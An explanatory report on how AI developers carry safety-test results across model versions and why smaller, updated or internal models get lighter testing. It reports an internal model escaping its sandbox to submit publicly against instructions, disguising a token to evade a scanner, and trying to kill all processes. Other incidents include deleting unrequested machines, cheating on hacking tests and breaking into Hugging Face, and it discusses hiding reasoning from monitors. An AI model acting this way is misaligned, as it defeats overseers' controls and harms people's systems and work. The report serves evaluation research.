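Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an older model got right and its update got wrong, using real updates to open models with 7–9 billion weights. In one case, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one named the howler monkey. On HumanEval, the older models solved 43 to 125 of the problems the researchers kept, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those.

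They also tried to predict which answers would flip, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed. No measure worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Confidence was most useful for multiple choice and easier maths, while comparing probabilities more often added useful information on harder maths and code. A developer therefore can't rely on such measures to pick out the few questions that need retesting. The method also requires one version to score the other's answers, so an outside tester without access to the models' internals couldn't use it.

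An update that raises the overall score only slightly can still cause many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them in updates that improved performance less. This may be partly because a large gain leaves less room for losses. A screening suite with only one wording per task could also miss a decline, because *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) found that 55% of model updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task.

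Some flips are noise, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. The tester runs each question several times on both versions and divides the change in its success rate by the change that noise would typically produce. The change counts as reliable only if this ratio is above 1.96. A question that goes from three correct answers in ten to six would fall short, as the two Mythos checkpoints did.

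#### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

Recent work suggests that a model's scores on a few benchmarks can predict its other ordinary capability scores fairly well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks they shared. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. They tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from older models and a few of each new model's scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

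*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agentic scores from 100 short questions that need no tools. It tests the method on 14 models and four agentic benchmarks, leaving out one model at a time.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, points | Picks the better of two models |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research and tool use) | 5.77 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 2.09 | 79% |
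| SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems with images) | 2.23 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 | 90% |

The method saves a lot of money. One attempt at all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified cost about $595 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most of the short questions cost less than two cents each. Heron's developer could run 100 of the short questions on every checkpoint.

The errors are small enough to confirm that a model is still 30 points below a threshold, but too large to detect a three-point change between neighbouring versions. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but the worst accuracy at picking the better model, presumably because many models have similar scores. BenchPress is also less accurate when scores are close. It ranks two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their scores differ by at least five points, but 83.8% across all pairs.

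Both methods learn from differences between models, but carrying over a result depends on how a single model changes from one version to the next. The questions that PACE selected to estimate scores on SWE-bench Verified are heavily weighted toward visual puzzles and web pages, although the benchmark uses only text. These questions happen to separate strong models from weak ones. If Heron's developer trained it for another week on software problems alone, its real score could rise while its answers to visual puzzles stayed the same. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those used to build the method.

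Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting of each model in their data because closely related versions would have made prediction too easy. This suggests that neighbouring versions usually have similar scores, which supports reusing an earlier version's results for ordinary skills. It is much weaker support for reusing results on deception or sycophancy, which can change without affecting a maths score.

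Cheap tests also stop showing improvement once a model reaches the top score. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. The newer checkpoint's progress showed in the expensive network simulations.

### When to carry results over

Claude Opus 4.1 is a good example of a careful carry-over argument. Under the policy then in force, it was too similar to Opus 4 to need new tests for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company ran automated ones anyway to check its assumptions. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic also listed in detail the circumstances that could stop the Opus 4 analysis from applying to a later model. They include:

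- reasoning that has improved by at least as much as frontier models did in three months of early 2025
- at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model covered by the report
- a failure rate less than half that of Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests
- dangerous skills that peak early in fine-tuning and then decline for no clear reason, which could mean that the model is hiding them.

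Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 a shorter alignment audit, using the automated auditor, blackmail scenarios and SHADE-Arena, and found no major new concerns. It concluded that the analysis covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Screening results are less informative when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, so the third premise fails even if the model has gained no dangerous skill.

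Some of the listed circumstances have nothing to do with the model itself. The analysis could also lapse if a major government came to rely heavily on Claude for important decisions, or if too few of Anthropic's technical staff could see what a new deployment was doing. A carry-over argument for Heron would likewise need review if the developer gave the model access to users' email.

How far a result carries over depends mainly on what the developer found.

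| Finding about version A | Carry-over to B is sound when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| A can do something dangerous | The developer hasn't deliberately removed the skill | The developer has removed it and confirmed this with the original test |
| A can't do it | A is far below the threshold and B shows little growth on a related test that still has room for higher scores | A is close to the threshold, or B gets better tools or many more tokens |
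| A behaves well | The training data and reward signals for behaviour are the same, and B passes a broad audit | The developer has changed several signals at once, or B recognises tests more often |
| A behaves badly | The developer hasn't repeated the test that found the problem | B passes that test and similar new ones |
| A's safeguards work | The weights, filters and system prompt are all unchanged | Any of these has changed |

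As with triggers based on effective compute, the developer has to compare B with the last version that had a full assessment, because small changes add up. Anthropic's list does this for growth in reasoning, where the baseline is Opus 4 itself. For growth in reinforcement learning, the baseline is the latest model the report covers, so several successive increases of just under fivefold could each pass that condition.

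## Which versions are tested lightly

A developer that carries results over saves the most work on the versions it considers minor, so these end up with the fewest results of their own. Outsiders can recognise light testing by three signs:

- the version had fewer tests than the flagship, the most powerful model in its family
- no outside organisation tested it
- the developer published no report on it, or published one only after people had started using it

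The last sign can mislead, because a developer may have tested a version thoroughly without telling anyone. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card came out, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had done safety testing. That year, xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after release, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it didn't regard as a frontier model. Customers were badly informed in all three cases, but the dates don't show how much testing the companies had done.

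OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) came out on the day of the release, but it gives results for only two of the six hacking tests it lists, along with results for some simulated networks. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the other four or ran them and left the results out. One of the four is the search for flaws in widely used software, the only test on the list meant to detect the Critical level.

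thezvi finds that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's include, so a gap in an OpenAI card is weaker evidence that a test wasn't run than a gap in an Anthropic card.

### One model family in the summer of 2026

OpenAI released a preview, a flagship, two smaller models and an update of GPT-5.6 within six weeks and reported on all of them. The table covers this family because its models are easy to compare. It also includes an internal OpenAI model from the same summer and one pair of models from Anthropic. A sample chosen this way can't show how common light testing is across the industry and provides no evidence about Google, Meta or xAI in 2026.

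| Version | Tests | Outside evaluators named | What was tested | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview, limited release | Outside jailbreak tests unfinished | Jailbreak testers still at work | Pre-release versions | Own card, 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, flagship | Full set | AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, METR, SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoints and a railfree variant | At public release, 9 July |
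| GPT-5.6 Terra, cheaper | Most automated tests, but no forecasts of everyday behaviour | None for capabilities or alignment | Terra, with Sol's result used to rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Same card as Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fastest | As for Terra, but no test of control over written reasoning | None for capabilities or alignment | Luna, with Sol's result used in the same way | Same card as Sol |
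| August update of Sol and Luna | No self-improvement tests and one biology test fewer | None | Near-final checkpoints for hacking tests | At release, 6 August |
| Long-running model, internal only | OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests | None | Not stated | 20 July, after internal use had begun |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Seven areas, in one card for both | METR, for Mythos 5.1 | Mostly the final snapshot, but an earlier helpful-only one for most expert exercises | System card |

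Terra and Luna show the first two signs but not the third. OpenAI gives them the same safety ratings as Sol and describes them in the same card, but all five named outside evaluations of capabilities and alignment cover only Sol. The outside searches for jailbreaks probably covered Terra and Luna too, because OpenAI's account of its safeguards applies to the whole family unless it names a model.

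Some of OpenAI's own tests also covered only Sol. To forecast everyday behaviour, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. One prediction was that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break OpenAI's rules on harassment. A similar exercise with coding work inside OpenAI found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions rarely, but more often than GPT-5.5. In real internal use, Sol once failed to find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete. It picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. The card didn't show whether Terra or Luna had the same tendency when used for coding.

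OpenAI tested whether Sol and Terra could control their written reasoning, but did not test Luna. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to hide its plans from a monitor. Sol followed instructions to shape its reasoning in 1.3% of cases where that reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's rate was as low as that of earlier models. Because the two tested models differed, neither result is a good guide to Luna.

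An expensive product can also have few tests of its own. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs extra computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and tests Pro separately only when it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. This saves a lot of computing time, but OpenAI has to predict where the setting matters before it has test results for Pro.

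The preview reached customers before outside testing had finished. The four private organisations looking for jailbreaks started on 3 June and were still testing when trusted partners got the models on 26 June. OpenAI says it had fixed everything these testers found by the public launch, 13 days after the preview began.

Some updates and specialised models get their own reports, which make gaps in testing easier to spot but don't rule them out. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects its cards, listed separate reports on GPT-6 Cyber, the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 and two October updates involving GPT-6 Luna. The eight newest reports on the page also included one on GPT-6.1 Terra but none on GPT-6.1 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI held back.

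### When the tested version isn't the one on sale

For the August update, OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final checkpoints of Sol and Luna and applied the results to the models it released. It justified this by saying that it hadn't added any training designed to improve hacking after those checkpoints. This is a reasonable argument for a short gap, but training on ordinary coding can also make a model better at finding flaws in software, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

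OpenAI then ruled out the Critical level because the updated models' measured skills were similar to those of the July versions. The published scores only weakly support this. Sol solved 96.7% of the 63 hacking challenges in July and 97.06% in August, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement. The simulated networks were harder, and the August version of Sol broke into 10 of the 12 for which OpenAI reports a result. But the July card has no results for these networks, so readers can't use them to compare the two versions.

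The update also shows that a developer can skip a test when the result couldn't change the model's rating. OpenAI has three biology tests for the Critical level and counts a model as possibly Critical only if it scores above the threshold on at least two. The model had already scored below the threshold on two, so OpenAI didn't run the third.

| Test | July version of Sol | Threshold | Share of threshold |
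|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein that binds | 7.6% | 30% | 25% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.7% | 90% | 15% |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble (skipped in August) | 0.529 | 0.600 | 88% |

The reasoning is sound for the rating, and skipping the test saved computing time. But Sol had come closest to a threshold on that test. Running it would have shown whether that skill was growing, which OpenAI will want to know when it assesses the next model. A developer that stops testing once the rating is settled could run the remaining tests after release, so that they don't delay it.

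OpenAI also skipped all the self-improvement tests, because Sol did about as well as the July version on several measures of general intelligence. This is the usual argument for carrying over earlier results, but it is harder to judge here because OpenAI didn't name the measures.

The tested configuration can also differ from the one most customers use. OpenAI noted that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench reflected what the model can do under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. The default product refuses much of this work, so the score doesn't show what most customers can get from it. Outside testers usually depend on the developer to tell them which checkpoint resembles the product, as SecureBio did with Sol.

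### Variants without a name or an owner

Developers can privately enter unreleased variants on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" focuses mainly on fairness. A developer that enters many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this advantage. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer.

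Meta's highly ranked LMArena entry also differed from the model Meta released for download. It was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it later. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

The safety problem is that the public talked to variants with no published report. Meta may have tested the safety of all 27 or none. A high rank doesn't show which, because visitors vote for the answers they like and can't see whether a model has dangerous skills.

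Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have far more variants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones were made from others. Models further removed from the original tended to have shorter descriptions that relied more on templates and automatically generated text. An earlier study of 32,111 model cards on the site, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found that evaluation was among the sections most often left empty.

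Neither study counts how many variants have had safety tests, and an empty section could again mean either no testing or no reporting. But testing every variant is clearly impractical. Even at $13 per run, the price of the cheapest benchmark in Kapoor and colleagues' agent leaderboard, testing each model once would cost about $24 million. Most of these models have few users, so a tester could cover much of the use by testing the most downloaded variants. The maker of the original model could test a few typical kinds of fine-tuning before publishing the weights, since it can't withdraw them afterwards.

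### Models that stay inside the company

An internal model has no launch to prompt a system card or outside testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish reflect how those companies use the models internally.

The best-documented case is a general-purpose model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods, and which had become known for disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees noticed failures the existing tests hadn't caught while they had limited, monitored access to the model.

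In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve a public record for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the result.

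In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner didn't detect it. A test that checks one action at a time could approve each of these steps without detecting that together they bypass the scanner.

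OpenAI paused access to the model. It then:

- built new tests from the failures
- trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs
- added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it
- gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

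The replays are encouraging but inconclusive. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, so a replay that shows no problem may be partly luck. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. It was rated low severity, but someone with work running on that machine might have rated it higher.

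OpenAI had designed its pre-deployment tests for models that worked for shorter periods than this one, so adding more tests of the same kind would probably have found nothing. OpenAI says that improving the model on tests based on real failures made it behave better in use, which is a good reason to let a few people use a model under close watch before many do.

OpenAI employees can't use a new model internally until it has passed the alignment evaluations that the company introduced with Astra. These evaluations can't protect against accidents during training or during the evaluations themselves, since both happen before employees get access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company also introduced stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints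 and monitoring of complete runs, which apply during these earlier stages.

Outsiders still learn about internal models mostly when a company chooses to tell them. OpenAI described the long-running model's failures about two months after announcing its mathematical result. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models on a schedule, though often briefly.

### Is light testing proportionate?

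The case for testing smaller models less is that they can do less harm. On OpenAI's hacking challenges, Luna solved fewer than Terra, and Terra fewer than Sol. Expert hours are scarce, so testing Luna usually takes time away from testing Sol. The tests run on all three models also give some reassurance. On the most severe biology prompts, 94.3% of Sol's responses were safe, compared with 95.0% of Terra's and 94.6% of Luna's.

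Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol, but on the hacking challenges Terra did better than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from April, and Luna did better than GPT-5.4, from March. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, while Terra came out 11 weeks later without a named outside test of its capabilities. If testing were proportionate to skill, a small model that outperforms a recent flagship would get roughly the same tests as that flagship.

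Because GPT-5.5 was already on sale, a developer could fairly argue that a model with similar skills gives attackers little they didn't have before. That argument doesn't apply to how a model behaves, which can change in either direction from one model to the next. Terra and Sol, for example, differ in their control over their reasoning.

For everyday harms, the number of users matters as much as the model's skill:

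**expected failures = number of conversations × failure rate**

If a small version of Heron fails half as often as the flagship but has ten times as many conversations, it causes five times as many failures. Small models can also do work that users thought they were giving to a large one. OpenAI lets Codex hand simpler tasks to GPT-5.4 mini, and some ChatGPT users get the same model when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4. So it makes sense to spend fewer expert hours testing small models for weapons skills, but not to run fewer automated tests of how they treat people.

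OpenAI knew about a problem with the minor August update only because it had run those automated tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol gave unsafe replies significantly more often than the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't see the same problem when it tried the update on real users, so it released the update and said it would investigate the difference. It had made a similar choice with the GPT-4o update of 2025, when it trusted favourable user data over its testers' doubts. Self-harm rarely comes up in ordinary conversations, so an online trial could easily miss a small increase in unsafe replies.

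The serious incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence against light testing than they first appear. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during testing. Chan called a lack of safety testing and missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but he didn't say which ones.

The evidence for missing safeguards is much stronger than the evidence for missing tests. Gioino reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the evaluation and that Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring the company uses on public versions. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is OpenAI's own judgement, but it suggests that the configuration was the cause.

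Heavy testing didn't guarantee good behaviour either. After the attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol was the most thoroughly tested member of its family, and outside testers had already seen signs of the problem. AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its hacking tests and once set off a security alert by running code on an outside service. Nobody has reported a similar check of Terra or Luna.

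None of these cases shows that more testing would have prevented the incident, and no study has linked the amount of testing a version gets to how often it later causes harm. A simple comparison could mislead, because developers test their most powerful models the most, and those models are also the most able to break into another company's systems. Heavily tested versions might therefore have more incidents than lightly tested ones even if testing reduces harm. A fair comparison would need reports on the testing and incidents of versions that are similarly capable but were tested by different amounts.
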